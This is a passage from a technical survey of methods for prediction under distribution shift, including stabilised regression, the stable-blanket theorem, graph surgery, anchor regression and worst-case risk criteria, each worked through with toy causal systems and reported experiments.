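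Izmailov and colleagues designed a prior that keeps such weights small. It improved the average on most kinds of corruption, but the average still did worse than a single network on images with altered contrast. Linear models largely avoid this problem because their average prediction equals that of the single best fit. The one-feature example still has a related weakness, because the training data don't constrain p and the shift multiplies any error in p by t.

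*Learning to Explore for Stochastic Gradient MCMC* (2024) also found that near-exact averaging generally performed worst on corrupted images. *Deep ensembles*, which average the predictions of several networks trained separately in the usual way, did better at every level of corruption than the paper's own sampling method and an earlier one. According to Izmailov and colleagues, ensembles avoid the problem because training pushes each network's unconstrained weights towards zero.

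Information about the new domain also helps. *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks* (2022) adjusts the network's internal features on corrupted images to match their statistics on the training data. This often improved near-exact averaging more than twice as much as it improved ensembles. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, let the prior depend on the new inputs, so predictions become less certain far from the training data. They report better accuracy and calibration than existing methods.

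Sørensen, Richter and colleagues, in *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (October 2026), still called the benefit of approximate averaging under shift "unsettled". They trained networks to recognise sleep stages in recordings from ordinary mice, then tested nine approximate methods on five other groups, including narcoleptic mice, mice from other laboratories and rats. With one network design, the best method raised the average F1 score on the new groups from 76.0 for a single network to 82.5. With the other design, it raised the score from 77.1 to 79.7. On recordings like those in training, the gains were at most 2.2 points. The methods that average over separately trained networks did best overall. None of the nine was the near-exact sampler that failed in 2021, so the two results are compatible.

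Averaging over weights can't replace averaging over graphs, because every network in these experiments estimates the same quantity, the distribution of Y given X in the training domain. In the one-feature example, each network would learn a slope close to β, so their average would also have a slope close to β. If Y causes X, that average has the same error as a single all-feature predictor, and the error grows with t².

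## Weighting feature sets by their stability

Averaging over graphs requires a prior over graphs, and observational data cannot correct that prior among graphs in the same equivalence class. *Stabilised regression*, proposed by Pfister and colleagues, instead averages predictions over feature sets and sets the weights by comparing the training domains. It uses many sets that appear stable rather than just one because any test of stability can be wrong.

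### The algorithm

1. Choose the feature sets to examine. With up to about 15 features, use every subset. With more, first discard features that predict Y poorly, then draw subsets at random. About 1,000 were often enough.
2. For each set, regress Y on its features using the pooled training domains.
3. Give each set a stability score, the p-value of a test that the regression is the same in every domain. Discard sets that score below a cut-off, usually between 0.01 and 0.1.
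4. Give each remaining set a prediction score based on its mean squared error. Resample the data many times to see how much the best set's error varies by chance, and discard any set whose error is above the 99th percentile of that variation.
5. Average the predictions of the surviving sets with equal weights.

For step 3, Pfister and colleagues suggest the Chow test when there are two or three domains. The test fits a separate regression in each of two domains and checks whether the coefficients agree. With more domains, they compare the regression's errors across all domains at once.

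The cut-off in step 4 gets stricter as the sample size grows. With normal noise, it keeps sets with errors up to about 33% above the best when there are 100 cases, but only up to about 10% above when there are 1,000. With a lot of data, stabilised regression therefore comes close to picking the single most predictive accepted set.

### Why weights based on fit go wrong

Bayesian model averaging can also run over feature sets, but its weights reward only fit to the training data, with a penalty for extra features. A toy model from Pfister and colleagues shows the difference. It has one parent of Y, X1, and two children, X2 and X3:

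- X1 = U1
- Y = X1 + U_Y
- X2 = Y + I + U2
- X3 = Y + U3

The U terms are independent normal noise with variance 1, and I is a constant that differs between domains. (The published equation for X3 also contains I. This must be a misprint, because the paper treats X3 as a feature that helps in new domains.)

Suppose two training domains have 100 cases each, with I = 1 in one and I = −1 in the other. The new domain has I = 5.

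| Features used | Risk in training | Invariant? | Risk in new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| X1 | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| X3 | 0.67 | Yes | 0.67 |
| X1, X3 | 0.50 | Yes | 0.50 |
| X2 | 1 | No | 7 |
| X1, X2 | 0.67 | No | 3.33 |
| X2, X3 | 0.50 | No | 2 |
| All three | 0.40 | No | 1.36 |

Under the Bayesian information criterion, a standard approximation to the marginal likelihood, the set of all three features gets about 300 million times the weight of any other set, so the average is effectively the all-feature predictor, even though X2 plainly shifts in the training data. Stabilised regression will almost always reject the four sets that contain X2, because in each of them the prediction of Y differs between the domains by more than six standard errors. Of the other four, only {X1, X3} passes the prediction cut-off.

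The all-feature predictor still has the lower risk in the new domain until I reaches about 1.87. Larger shifts in training would also make this predictor safer by lowering its weight on X2. For linear systems, Pfister and colleagues prove that the weights on unstable features shrink to zero as the training shifts grow without limit. Stabilised regression is therefore most useful when the training shifts are large enough to detect but smaller than those in the new domain.

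### The stable-blanket theorem

In the toy model, stabilised regression ends up with the stable blanket, {X1, X3}. Pfister and colleagues prove that this is the best set to aim for under three conditions:

- The causal graph has no cycles and is the same in every admissible domain.
- No hidden variable affects two or more of the recorded variables, apart from the interventions themselves.
- No intervention acts directly on Y.

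By the theorem, the average of Y given the stable blanket is then the same function in every admissible domain, and no other feature set with this property has a lower average squared error across the domains.

The proof starts by removing the shifted children of Y and all their descendants. Call the remaining features N.

1. No invariant set contains a removed feature. Once we know the value of a shifted child, learning about the shift also tells us about Y.
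2. N is itself invariant, because its features block every path from an intervention to Y.
3. Every invariant set is therefore a subset of N. Extra features cannot raise the lowest achievable squared error, so no invariant set predicts better than N.
4. Given the stable blanket, the rest of N carries no information about Y, so the stable blanket predicts as well as N.

The first step also needs faithfulness, which Kühne and colleagues state as an assumption when they derive the theorem from their own results. Without it, a coincidence can break the theorem. Suppose Y has variance 1, no parents and one child X. In one domain X = Y plus noise of variance 1, and in the other X = Y/2 plus noise of variance 3/4. The best prediction of Y from X is X/2 in both domains, so X counts as stable although its mechanism has changed. This prediction has risk 1/2 in the first domain and 3/4 in the second,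 while the stable blanket is empty and has risk 1 in both.

### Simulations and a gene study

Pfister and colleagues simulated 1,000 linear systems with ten features and an outcome. In each system, the means of four interventions varied between −1 and 1 across five training domains and between −10 and 10 across ten new domains. In 542 systems the stable blanket equalled the Markov blanket, and all the methods predicted about equally well. In the other 458, ordinary regression did not generalise. Anchor regression, which limits how much the errors vary between domains, also failed to generalise because the new shifts were larger than those in training. Stabilised regression did best, including against instrumental-variable regression, which has the same goal but directly fits one function whose average error is equal in every domain.

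The results were similar in a simulation with 1,000 features and 100 cases per domain, where a lasso first reduced the features to ten. The lead over instrumental-variable regression was larger. In both simulations, the mechanisms that shifted in the new domains had already shifted in training.

The gene study used liver samples from mice of 57 inbred strains, with a low-fat and a high-fat diet as the two domains. The data contain 315 measurements of the protein levels of 3,939 genes. Y was the protein level of Hmgcs1, a gene in the pathway that makes cholesterol, and the data included 15 other known members of that pathway. Pfister and colleagues kept the 50 proteins most correlated with Y and tried 5,000 random sets of up to six of them. They repeated this on subsamples and counted how often the analysis selected each protein.

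The method was run both with and without the stability cut-off. Proteins selected with the cut-off have a stable relationship with Y. Those that matter only without it predict Y in at least one diet, but their relationship with Y changes between diets.

The paper labels 19 genes in its results plot. Ten belong to the cholesterol pathway, three belong to adjacent pathways, three have a plausible link to the cholesterol pathway, and three have no clear link. A random draw of 19 genes would usually contain no members of the cholesterol pathway.

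In a wider test on seven pathways, stabilised regression recovered pathway members at least as well as competing methods in most cases. Its lead was smaller on protein data, where ranking genes by correlation often did very well. These tests measure whether the method finds related genes. Pathway lists cannot be used to confirm which relationships are stable, and the study did not measure prediction in a new domain.

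### When people respond to the predictor

In the gene study, the domains don't depend on the predictor. Kühne and colleagues study the case where they do, which they call a *prediction-intervention game*. A leader publishes a predictor, and a follower who sees it changes the mechanisms of some features to suit their own objective. The leader's risk is the predictor's error in the resulting domain.

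One example is American credit scoring. Some companies charge a fee to add an applicant to a stranger's well-kept credit card account, which improves the applicant's record without making them more likely to repay. In 2007 the score developer FICO announced that it would ignore such accounts, but after warnings that this might break lending rules, it reduced their weight instead.

Their first result strengthens the stable-blanket theorem, which concerned average error. In every domain the follower can create, the stable-blanket predictor has the lowest risk among all predictors that avoid the shifted children of Y and their descendants. That includes the parent predictor. But the follower may choose a different domain for each predictor, so the leader also needs to know how the follower will react. Kühne and colleagues show that the stable blanket is still at least as good as the parents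 for two kinds of follower:

- A follower who wants to maximise the leader's error. The stable blanket is no worse in any domain, so its largest error is no worse either.
- A follower who wants a higher or lower average prediction and pays a cost that doesn't depend on the predictor. Both predictors are right on average in every domain, so they offer the follower the same gains and lead to the same choice of domain.

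With other objectives, the order can reverse. In one of their examples, if the leader uses the parents, a follower who wants predictions close to zero moves to a domain that is easier to predict. Using the parents then gives a risk of 2/9, compared with 1/4 for the stable blanket.

The stable blanket can also lose to predictors that use the features it excludes. Suppose Y is a fair coin flip and the follower controls X2, a child of Y. Another child, X1, always equals Y if X2 = 0 and differs from Y 10% of the time if X2 = 1. X1 is downstream of a shifted child, so the stable blanket is empty and its predictor always predicts 1/2, with risk 0.25. A predictor that uses both features can achieve a risk of at most 0.09, whatever the follower does to X2. Kühne and colleagues prove that the stable blanket is worst-case optimal if the follower can turn every shifted child into pure noise and no unshifted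 child is downstream of a shifted one.

They tested the theory on a simulated linear system in which the follower can move one parent and one child of Y by up to b. Their equations give a training risk of 0.16 when predicting from the parents, 0.083 from the stable blanket and 0.016 from all five features. The first two risks do not change when the follower acts. A follower who raises the child by b adds about 0.33b² to the risk of the all-feature predictor, which then does worse than the stable blanket above b = 0.45 and worse than the parents above b = 0.66. Followers trained to maximize the risk can only lower these thresholds. In a non-linear version, the risk of the stable blanket rose somewhat with b, mainly because the follower moved Y to values at which the safe child was less informative.

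A test on real measurements used a light tunnel, a laboratory device with a coloured light source and three pairs of light sensors. Y was a yes-or-no variable computed from one sensor, and the follower could disturb the third pair. The published information about the device suggests a causal graph in which the light settings are the only safe features. But tests on the training data contradicted this graph, probably because of a hidden influence such as background light.

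A version of stabilised regression for yes-or-no outcomes was trained on three domains without a graph, and it selected the light settings and the second pair of sensors. It had the lowest error except when the follower had almost no freedom. Only one feature set passed both cut-offs, so the experiment supports the method's selection of sets but doesn't test the averaging.

When some causes are hidden, averaging predictors from different invariant sets can itself lower the risk. Kühne and colleagues construct a system with two invariant sets, {X1} and {X2, X3}, whose union is not invariant. For one choice of coefficients, the predictors based on these sets have risks of 0.80 and 0.75, and their equal average has a risk of 0.69 in every domain. However, with enough data, step 4 of stabilised regression would discard the weaker set and lose this gain.

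### Measuring variation instead of testing for it

Stabilised regression, like Invariant Causal Prediction, still uses a test to sort feature sets into stable and unstable. *Bayesian Hierarchical Invariant Prediction* (BHIP; Madaleno, Sand and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates how much each feature's effect varies across domains. BHIP regresses Y on all features at once, with separate coefficients in each domain. It assumes that a feature's coefficients come from a common normal distribution, whose mean and spread it learns from the data.

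A feature counts as an invariant cause if its effect is clearly different from zero and its *pooling factor* is close to 1. The pooling factor is 1 − A/B, where A is the variance across domains of the estimated deviations from the common mean, and B is the expected variance of the deviations once their uncertainty is included. Madaleno and colleagues show that, as data and domains accumulate, the factor approaches 1 for a coefficient that is the same in every domain and 0 for one that varies across domains.

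Because BHIP fits one model instead of testing 2^d sets, its running time grows much more slowly with the number of features, d. In a simulation of how long buses wait at stops, the true causes were the numbers of passengers getting on and off. With 500 cases per stop, BHIP found both causes, while Invariant Causal Prediction found only the number getting on. With 100 cases per stop, both methods found only the number getting on. In simulations with ten features, BHIP recovered the exact invariant set in nearly every run as the number of domains rose towards 20. On ten yeast genes with a previously reported cause, BHIP returned that cause for seven, compared with six for Invariant Causal Prediction and eight for a concurrent Bayesian method by Wu and colleagues.

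A high pooling factor can also mean that there are too few data to tell the domains apart, much as an underpowered test accepts an unstable set. A more basic problem is that a coefficient in a regression on all features can be stable when the feature is unsafe, and vice versa. The skin-cancer system shows both errors:

- If the mean of X3's mechanism shifts, the best coefficients are still 1/3 for every feature, and only the intercept changes. A model with a separate intercept for each domain would rate X3 as stable.
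- If the noise in X3 doubles its standard deviation in one domain, the coefficients of X1 and X2 rise from 0.33 to 0.44 there. The true parents then look unstable, although {X1, X2} is an invariant set.

All of these experiments test whether BHIP finds causes. None measures its predictions in a new domain.

### A child that shifts only later

In the skin-cancer system, suppose the mechanisms of X1, X2 and X3 all vary across the training domains, but the mechanism of X4 stays fixed until the model is in use. {X1, X2} and {X1, X2, X4} both pass the stability cut-off, but with more than about ten cases the prediction cut-off discards {X1, X2}, the set of parents. Stabilised regression then gives all its weight to the set with X4, just as picking the most predictive accepted set would. BHIP gives no grounds for excluding X4 either, because X4's mechanism did not vary in training.

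The table compares this result with the parent predictor and with an equal average of both accepted sets, which the method would give without the prediction cut-off.

| Shift in X4 | Stabilised regression | Parents only | Equal average of both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 1 | 1.19 |
| 5 | 6.75 | 1 | 2.19 |

If only X3 varied in training, eight sets would be invariant, and small samples would make the exposure worse. With fewer than about 100 cases, {X1, X4} and {X2, X4} also tend to pass the prediction cut-off. Both give X4 a weight of 2/3, compared with 1/2 in the full stable set, so including them in the average makes the predictor depend more on X4.

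Pfister and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that any shift that could change the relation between a feature set and Y also changes it across the training domains.

An analyst who suspects that X4 could shift can keep the parents in the average despite their higher training error. If T is the average of t² over the new domains the analyst expects, the best weight on the set with X4 is 2/(2 + T), with the rest on the parents, so equal weights are best when T = 2. The resulting coefficient on X4 is 1/(2 + T), the same as ordinary regression would have given if X4's mechanism had varied that much in training. The analyst has to choose T from knowledge of the system, because X4's mechanism did not shift in the training data.

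## Choosing a predictor for the worst case

An average over graphs can do well on average and still predict badly under the graph that is true. An analyst who can't accept this can choose the predictor whose largest possible risk is smallest:

minimise over predictors f: the maximum over graphs G, and over domains P in D(G), of R_P(f)

G ranges over the graphs that the data and the experts have not ruled out. D(G) is the set of domains that the shifts allowed under G can produce, and R_P(f) is the risk of f in domain P. The calculation does not require probabilities for the graphs, but the analyst has to decide which graphs and shifts to include, and one far-fetched graph or shift can determine the answer.

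### Worst-case risk and worst-case regret

Some domains are harder to predict in than others, whatever predictor is used. The *regret* of a predictor in a domain is its risk minus the lowest risk any available predictor could have there. Minimising the largest regret can select a different predictor from minimising the largest risk.

Suppose there are two possible domains, and X has variance 1 in both. In domain A, Y equals X plus noise of variance 4. In domain B, Y is unrelated to X and has variance 1. The predictor bX has risk 4 + (1 − b)² in A and 1 + b² in B. For any slope between 0 and 1, A has the larger risk, so minimising worst-case risk gives b = 1, the best slope for A, even though the best slope for B is 0. The regrets are (1 − b)² in A and b² in B, so minimising worst-case regret gives b = 1/2, with a regret of 1/4 in each domain.

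Freni, Fries and colleagues (2025) point out in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* that the noisiest domain can dominate worst-case squared error in this way. They also prove that the largest regret over the training domains equals the largest regret over all mixtures of those domains. This guarantee does not cover new domains outside those mixtures.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves a related result for reinforcement learning agents. A policy is near-optimal under every distribution of situations if and only if it nearly minimises worst-case regret. This equivalence assumes that some policy has zero regret everywhere, but no predictor in the example above does.

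In the skin-cancer system the two criteria agree. A predictor that knew the size of the shift could correct for it and would have risk 1/3 at every t, so regret is always the risk minus 1/3.

### Graph surgery

If a shift can be of any size, a natural approach is to use no information that depends on a shifting mechanism. Selecting an invariant set does this by dropping features, which sometimes leaves none to predict with. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2019) proposed *graph surgery*, which removes the unstable mechanism and keeps the feature.

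In one example, a model diagnoses lung cancer (Y) from chest pain (C) and aspirin use (A). Cancer causes pain and aspirin relieves it. Smoking, which is not recorded, causes cancer and also leads doctors to prescribe aspirin. Prescribing policies differ between hospitals, so the shift set is {A}. Any prediction that conditions on aspirin use or pain depends on the prescribing policy, so the only invariant set is the empty one.

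Graph surgery asks what the prediction would be if someone had set each patient's aspirin use directly, which is written do(A). Aspirin use would then carry no information about smoking, but it would still affect how to interpret pain:

P(Y | C, do(A)) is proportional to P(Y) × P(C | Y, A)

Neither factor on the right involves the prescribing policy. Suppose 10% of patients have cancer. Without aspirin, pain occurs in 80% of patients with cancer and 20% of the others. With aspirin, these rates fall to 40% and 5%. A patient in pain then has a 31% probability of cancer without aspirin (0.08/0.26) and 47% with it (0.04/0.085). Pain despite aspirin is therefore stronger evidence of cancer than pain without it, in every hospital.

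The algorithm tries every subset of the features outside the shift set. For each subset, it checks whether the training data and the graph determine the distribution of Y after the intervention. Of the predictors that pass, it returns the one with the lowest loss on held-out training data. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that every predictor it returns is stable, and that it fails only when no stable predictor of this kind exists. They also prove that it finds a stable predictor in strictly more systems than feature selection does.

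The method can give stable predictions even when the mechanism of Y shifts, in which case no invariant set exists, but these predictions can be inaccurate. In the aspirin example, the method then keeps only P(C | Y, A) and treats cancer and no cancer as equally likely beforehand. The patient with pain despite aspirin would get a cancer probability of 89%, although the correct probability at a cancer rate of 10% is 47%.

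Graph surgery requires a known graph. *I-SPEC* (2020) extends the method to an equivalence class of graphs, using an algorithm that returns a formula only if that formula is valid for every graph in the class. For the three-variable chain with X2 shifting, no such formula exists, because intervening on X2 changes Y if X2 is a cause of Y but not if it is an effect.

### When using all the stable information is worse

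Graph surgery usually gives several stable predictors to choose from, one for each subset of the stable features. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2023) show in *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* that the predictor using all the stable features can have a higher worst-case risk than one using only some of them, although one would expect extra stable information to help.

They first give a condition under which the full stable set has the lowest worst-case risk among stable predictors. The condition is that Y has no arrow directly into any descendant of its shifted children, other than the shifted children themselves. The skin-cancer system meets this condition because its shifted child, X3, has no descendants, so the best choice is the stable blanket. In systems that meet the condition, the prediction after surgery is the same as an ordinary prediction from an invariant set, so the earlier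 argument for invariant sets applies.

In their counter-example, Y affects a shifted feature, and both affect a stable feature. Laboratory testing has this structure. Whether a doctor orders the test depends on the disease and varies between hospitals, while the result depends on the disease and on whether the test was done.

Suppose 10% of patients are ill and the test is right 90% of the time. Graph surgery predicts a 10% probability of illness for an untested patient, 50% after a positive result, and 1.2% after a negative result. The alternative is to ignore the test and predict 10% for everyone.

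| Who is tested in the new domain | Risk using test results | Risk ignoring them |
|---|---|---|
| Only the ill | 0.041 | 0.090 |
| Everyone | 0.055 | 0.090 |
| Nobody | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Only the healthy | 0.104 | 0.090 |

If a hospital tests only healthy people, every positive result is false and the test detects no ill patients. The predictor that uses the test is then worse than the one that ignores it. Liu and colleagues' printed check of their numbers must contain an error, because it gives 994 for a quantity that cannot exceed 1. Recomputing the risks from their probabilities still supports their conclusion, giving 0.00125 with the full stable set and 0.00100 without the stable feature.

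### Searching for the worst shift

When the condition fails, the analyst has to estimate the worst-case risk of each subset. Liu and colleagues prove that the worst shift always makes each shifted feature a fixed function of its parents. In the table, the function is "test the healthy and not the ill". For each subset, their method represents this function with a small neural network and trains it to make the predictor's loss as large as possible. It then keeps the subset with the smallest worst-case loss. The training data must include at least two domains that differ in each mechanism that may shift.

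Many subsets must give the same prediction, so the method tests only one from each group of equivalent subsets. For example, if X1 affects Y only through X2, then {X2} and {X1, X2} are equivalent, because X1 adds nothing once X2 is known. Every graph in the equivalence class of the true one gives the same groups, so the analyst can form them without knowing the arrow directions that observational data leave undetermined. The number of groups grows only polynomially with the number of features if most variables lie on a few long chains.

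Liu and colleagues tested the method on 757 patients from a study of Alzheimer's disease. The outcome was a questionnaire score for how well a person manages everyday activities. The features included the volumes of 22 brain regions, and the domains were seven age groups. The graph they inferred from the data violated the safety condition, so the method had to search. It examined 25,307 groups instead of 2^25 (about 34 million) subsets, which took 42 hours instead of an estimated 6.4 years.

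In each of three repeats, they trained on four randomly chosen age groups and tested on the other three.

| Method | Largest error in a new age group | Standard deviation of error across groups |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 1.399 | 0.299 |
| Invariant Causal Prediction | 1.176 | 0.155 |
| Anchor regression | 1.138 | 0.159 |
| Graph surgery, choosing by held-out training loss | 1.069 | 0.129 |
| Liu and colleagues | 0.890 | 0.038 |

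The two surgery-based methods choose from the same family of predictors in different ways. Subsets with lower held-out loss on the training domains tended to have higher worst-case error in the new domains, so the usual way of choosing a model was misleading. But the evidence comes from only three splits of one data set, and the smallest age group had 27 patients.

### What remains when shifts are unlimited

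Liu and colleagues assume that the analyst can learn from the data which mechanisms shift. Suppose instead that the analyst of the skin-cancer system knows the graph but not which of the two symptoms is safe. If both may shift without limit, the parent predictor has the smallest worst-case risk, by the argument in the first section. That risk is 1, twice the risk of 1/2 for an analyst who knows that X4 is safe.

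If exactly one symptom will shift and the analyst doesn't know which, the parents are still the best linear choice. With any weight on X3, the risk grows without limit as the shift in X3 grows, and the same is true of X4. A non-linear predictor can do better, because a large shift is easy to detect. One such predictor takes the gap between each symptom and X1 + X2, replaces any gap outside the range −1 to 1 with the nearer end of that range, and adds 0.3 times each resulting gap to X1 + X2. If one symptom shifts by any constant amount, this predictor's risk stays below 0.84.

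The situation is worse if the graphs disagree about whether a shifting feature is a cause or an effect. In the one-feature example, both graphs imply the same distribution of X in the new domain, but the best predictions under them differ by βt at every value of X. Any predictor, linear or not, therefore has a risk of at least σ² + β²t²/4 under one of the two graphs, even if the analyst knows t. If t is unlimited, no predictor has a bounded worst-case risk.

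The predictor halfway between the two, βX − βt/2, has the smallest worst-case risk. Compared with averaging at p = 0.6, it raises the expected excess risk over σ² from 0.24β²t² to 0.25β²t², but lowers the excess risk under the less favourable graph from 0.36β²t² to 0.25β²t².

Other features can sometimes restore a bound on the risk. In the three-variable chain, where X2 may be a cause or an effect of Y and only its mechanism shifts, the predictor 2X1 has risk 2 under all three graphs, whatever the size of the shift. If X2 causes Y, a shift that moves Y by 2t/3 moves X1 by t/3, so 2X1 moves by the same amount as Y. If X2 is an effect of Y, neither X1 nor Y moves. However, 2X1 does no better in the training domain than always predicting the training average, which also has risk 2 there.

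### Limiting the size of the shift

Real shifts have limits, and a rough idea of them can make the worst case much less severe. In the skin-cancer system, consider a mixture of the two extreme predictors, with weight v on the all-feature predictor and 1 − v on the parent predictor:

(1 − v)(X1 + X2) + v(X1 + X2 + X3 + X4)/3

When the mechanism of X3 shifts by t, the error of this mixture is

(1 − 2v/3)U_Y − v(U3 + U4 + t)/3

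The noise terms are independent with variance 1, so the risk is (1 − 2v/3)² + 2v²/9 + v²t²/9, which simplifies to

1 − 4v/3 + (6 + t²)v²/9

The risk increases with the size of the shift, so if the analyst believes t lies between −T and T, the worst case is at the ends of that range. Setting the derivative of the risk with respect to v to zero at t = T gives the best weight, v = 6/(6 + T²), and a worst-case risk of 1 − 4/(6 + T²).

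| Largest shift planned for, T | Weight v | Worst-case risk | Risk if X3 does not shift | Worst-case risk of all-feature predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 3.11 |

At every finite T above zero, the mixture has a lower worst-case risk than either the parents alone or all the features. It is also fairly robust to a wrong guess about T, because its risk stays below that of the parents until t reaches √(6 + 2T²), which is about 3.7 for T = 2. At t = 5, the mixture for T = 2 has risk 1.44, compared with 1 for the parents and 3.11 for all the features.

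The same weight also minimises the average risk if t varies and the average of t² is T². The mixture reduces the weight on both children equally. This is the best linear choice if one of them will shift, the analyst doesn't know which, and the parents may shift freely. An analyst who knows that X4 won't shift can do better by reducing only the weight on X3.

### Anchor regression

Several training domains can show which child to trust less. *Anchor regression* (2018) uses an *anchor*, a variable that nothing else in the system affects and that records differences between groups of cases, such as the hospital or the time period. The method chooses the linear predictor that minimises

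average squared error + λ × (average squared part of the error that the anchor can predict)

With λ = 0, this is ordinary regression. A larger λ favours predictors whose average error is nearly the same in every group.

*Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (Oberst, Thams and colleagues, 2021) restates the main theorem that, in a linear system, the sum above equals the worst-case risk over all interventions that raise the anchor's average square to at most 1 + λ times its training value. The analyst doesn't need to know the graph, and the theorem allows hidden variables and a direct effect of the anchor on Y.

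In the skin-cancer system, suppose the mean of X3's mechanism is 1 too high in half the training cases and 1 too low in the other half. Choosing λ = 3 protects against shifts up to t = 2, and the predictor is

(5X1 + 5X2 + X3 + 5X4)/11

Anchor regression has a worst-case risk of 0.45 up to t = 2, compared with 0.60 for the mixture, because it reduces the weight of the unstable child and relies on the other child. At t = 5 its risk is only 0.63. As λ grows, the predictor approaches the stable blanket.

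Sometimes the analyst has only a noisy measurement of the anchor. Oberst and colleagues show that the protection then shrinks by an amount that cannot be determined from the data. For example, if half the variance of the measurement is noise, λ = 3 protects against 2.5 times the training variation instead of 4 times. In the earlier example, the limit on t falls from 2 to about 1.6. Two separate noisy measurements are enough to restore the full guarantee.

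Two later methods relax other assumptions:

- Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, also protect against changes in the amount of noise, not only in the means. Their method, DRIG, adds a penalty for the amount by which the risk in the other training domains exceeds the lowest one. Anchor regression is the special case in which only means shift.
- Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, need only two training domains and finite variances. They assume neither a causal graph nor a linear system, and give an exact formula for the worst-case risk over a set of distributions. A setting controls the size of this set, which grows only in the directions in which the two domains differ.

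### Shifts that the training domains do not show

All these methods protect against larger versions of shifts that the training domains already contain. If X4 never shifted in training, anchor regression's penalty gives no reason to reduce the weight on X4. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, study this case for linear systems with hidden variables. Many models then fit the training data, and they match on the training domains but differ on the new one. The paper's criterion is the largest risk over all these models and, for each model, over the possible shifts.

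The one-feature example shows how this works when a hidden variable may affect both X and Y. Suppose X never shifted in training, so its true effect on Y could have either sign, and the analyst knows only that it is no larger than C in size. For a predictor bX and a shift of t, the worst-case risk is

σ² + (β − b)² + t²(C + |b|)²

The last term is large because the true effect may have the opposite sign to b. If C = β, with β positive, the best slope is β(1 − t²)/(1 + t²) for shifts below 1 and zero for larger ones. When the only choices were "X causes Y" and "Y causes X", the best prediction was halfway between them. Allowing hidden causes widens the range of possible effects, and the best predictor for shifts above 1 ignores X completely.

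Kostin and colleagues prove that this holds more generally. For large shifts in new directions, the best linear predictor puts no weight on those directions, and its risk still grows in proportion to the squared size of the shift. Without some limit on the true effects, the worst-case risk is infinite for every predictor. Anchor regression is close to optimal if the new shifts are tiny, but when all the shifts are in new directions, its worst-case risk grows at the same rate as ordinary regression's.

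The methods were also tested on single-cell gene data, where they predicted the activity of one gene from three others. The training data included cells in which one of the three genes had been switched off. When the test data had only this kind of change, anchor regression and DRIG did best. As more of the test cells had a different gene switched off, the existing methods fell further behind the predictor designed for unseen directions.

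### Worst-case bounds from a causal graph

A causal graph can narrow the set of possible models when the training domains alone don't. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, start from a known graph, possibly with hidden common causes, and a list of the mechanisms that may differ between each pair of domains. For a given classifier, they search all causal models that agree with the graph, the list and the training data for the one that gives the highest error in the new domain. They prove that this highest error is the tightest possible upper bound on the classifier's error there when the variables are discrete and the data unlimited.

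The same search can be used to build a classifier:

1. Start with any classifier and find the worst possible new domain for it.
2. Simulate data from that domain and add them to a collection.
3. Retrain the classifier to minimise its largest error over the collection.
4. Repeat until the worst case stops getting worse.

With unlimited data, the result has the smallest worst-case error that the assumptions allow.

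Jalaldoust and colleagues give an example in which predicting Y from its parents is a poor choice even though the error never changes. Y depends on ten causes plus noise, and a hidden variable links Y to an unstable feature W. Another feature, Z, copies Y nine times out of ten and W otherwise. The table gives error rates.

| Features used | Training domain 1 | Training domain 2 | New domain |
|---|---|---|---|
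| Causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| Causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

Z is partly a copy of an unstable feature, but it is wrong at most 10% of the time, no matter how W shifts. The algorithm found the classifier that uses Z alone. An analyst who considered only the parents would have made at least twice as many errors.

In a second test, classifiers had to recognise whether a handwritten digit was five or more, and the colour of the image usually indicated the answer in training. In the worst new domain, a classifier trained in the ordinary way had an error of about 95% because it had learned to rely on colour. The algorithm had an error of about 25%, the same as a classifier trained on grey images. The algorithm had an advantage in this comparison, since only it received the causal graph.

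### The charge of excessive caution

Singh, Joshi and colleagues (2021) argue in *Learning Under Adversarial and Interventional Shifts* that causal methods lose accuracy unnecessarily by guarding against shifts of unlimited size, which are unlikely in practice. Shen and colleagues also find causal predictors too conservative when shifts are moderate.

The worst-case criterion is only as reasonable as the set of domains it covers. For example, using the laboratory test's results is worse than ignoring them only if healthy patients are more than about 3.6 times as likely to be tested as ill ones. No sensible hospital has such a policy, yet the criterion rules out using the test because the set includes domains with that policy.

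Subbaswamy and colleagues reply that a method designed for shifts up to a certain size gives no guarantee for larger ones. For example, the mixture planned for T = 2 does worse than the parents at t = 5. They add that in safety-critical work the developer often doesn't know how large the shift will be. Their argument is strongest when errors would do serious harm and nobody knows what the new domain will look like. If the analyst has even a rough upper limit on t, using the formula for v is usually better than ignoring the children.

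Singh and colleagues suggest using the graph to specify which mechanisms may shift, and a separate limit to set how far. Their training method, RISe, minimises the worst-case risk over the smaller set of shifts that remains. But it assumes that there are no hidden variables and that only features without parents shift. The method therefore covers a change in the age of patients, but not a change in testing policy, which depends on disease, or a shift in X3.

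Thams and colleagues allow a wider range of shifts, including changes in testing policy, but they evaluate a finished predictor instead of training a new one. Their method searches for the most damaging shift within limits the analyst sets. Reweighting the training cases to imitate a new domain becomes unreliable when some cases get very large weights, so the method approximates the loss for small shifts with a quadratic function, which is easier to maximise. If the worst plausible shift does little harm, the analyst can keep the more accurate predictor.

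Experiments have not settled which side is right. Subbaswamy and colleagues predicted hourly bike rentals from the weather, leaving out one season at a time in each of two years. Graph surgery, which allows for unlimited shifts, had the lowest error in three of the eight seasons. Anchor regression, which limits the size of the shifts, was best or tied for best in the other five. Surgery's three wins were all among the four seasons, two in each year, where ordinary regression had its highest errors. In the remaining one of those four, surgery had the highest error of all the methods, 54.8 compared with 47.7 for ordinary regression.

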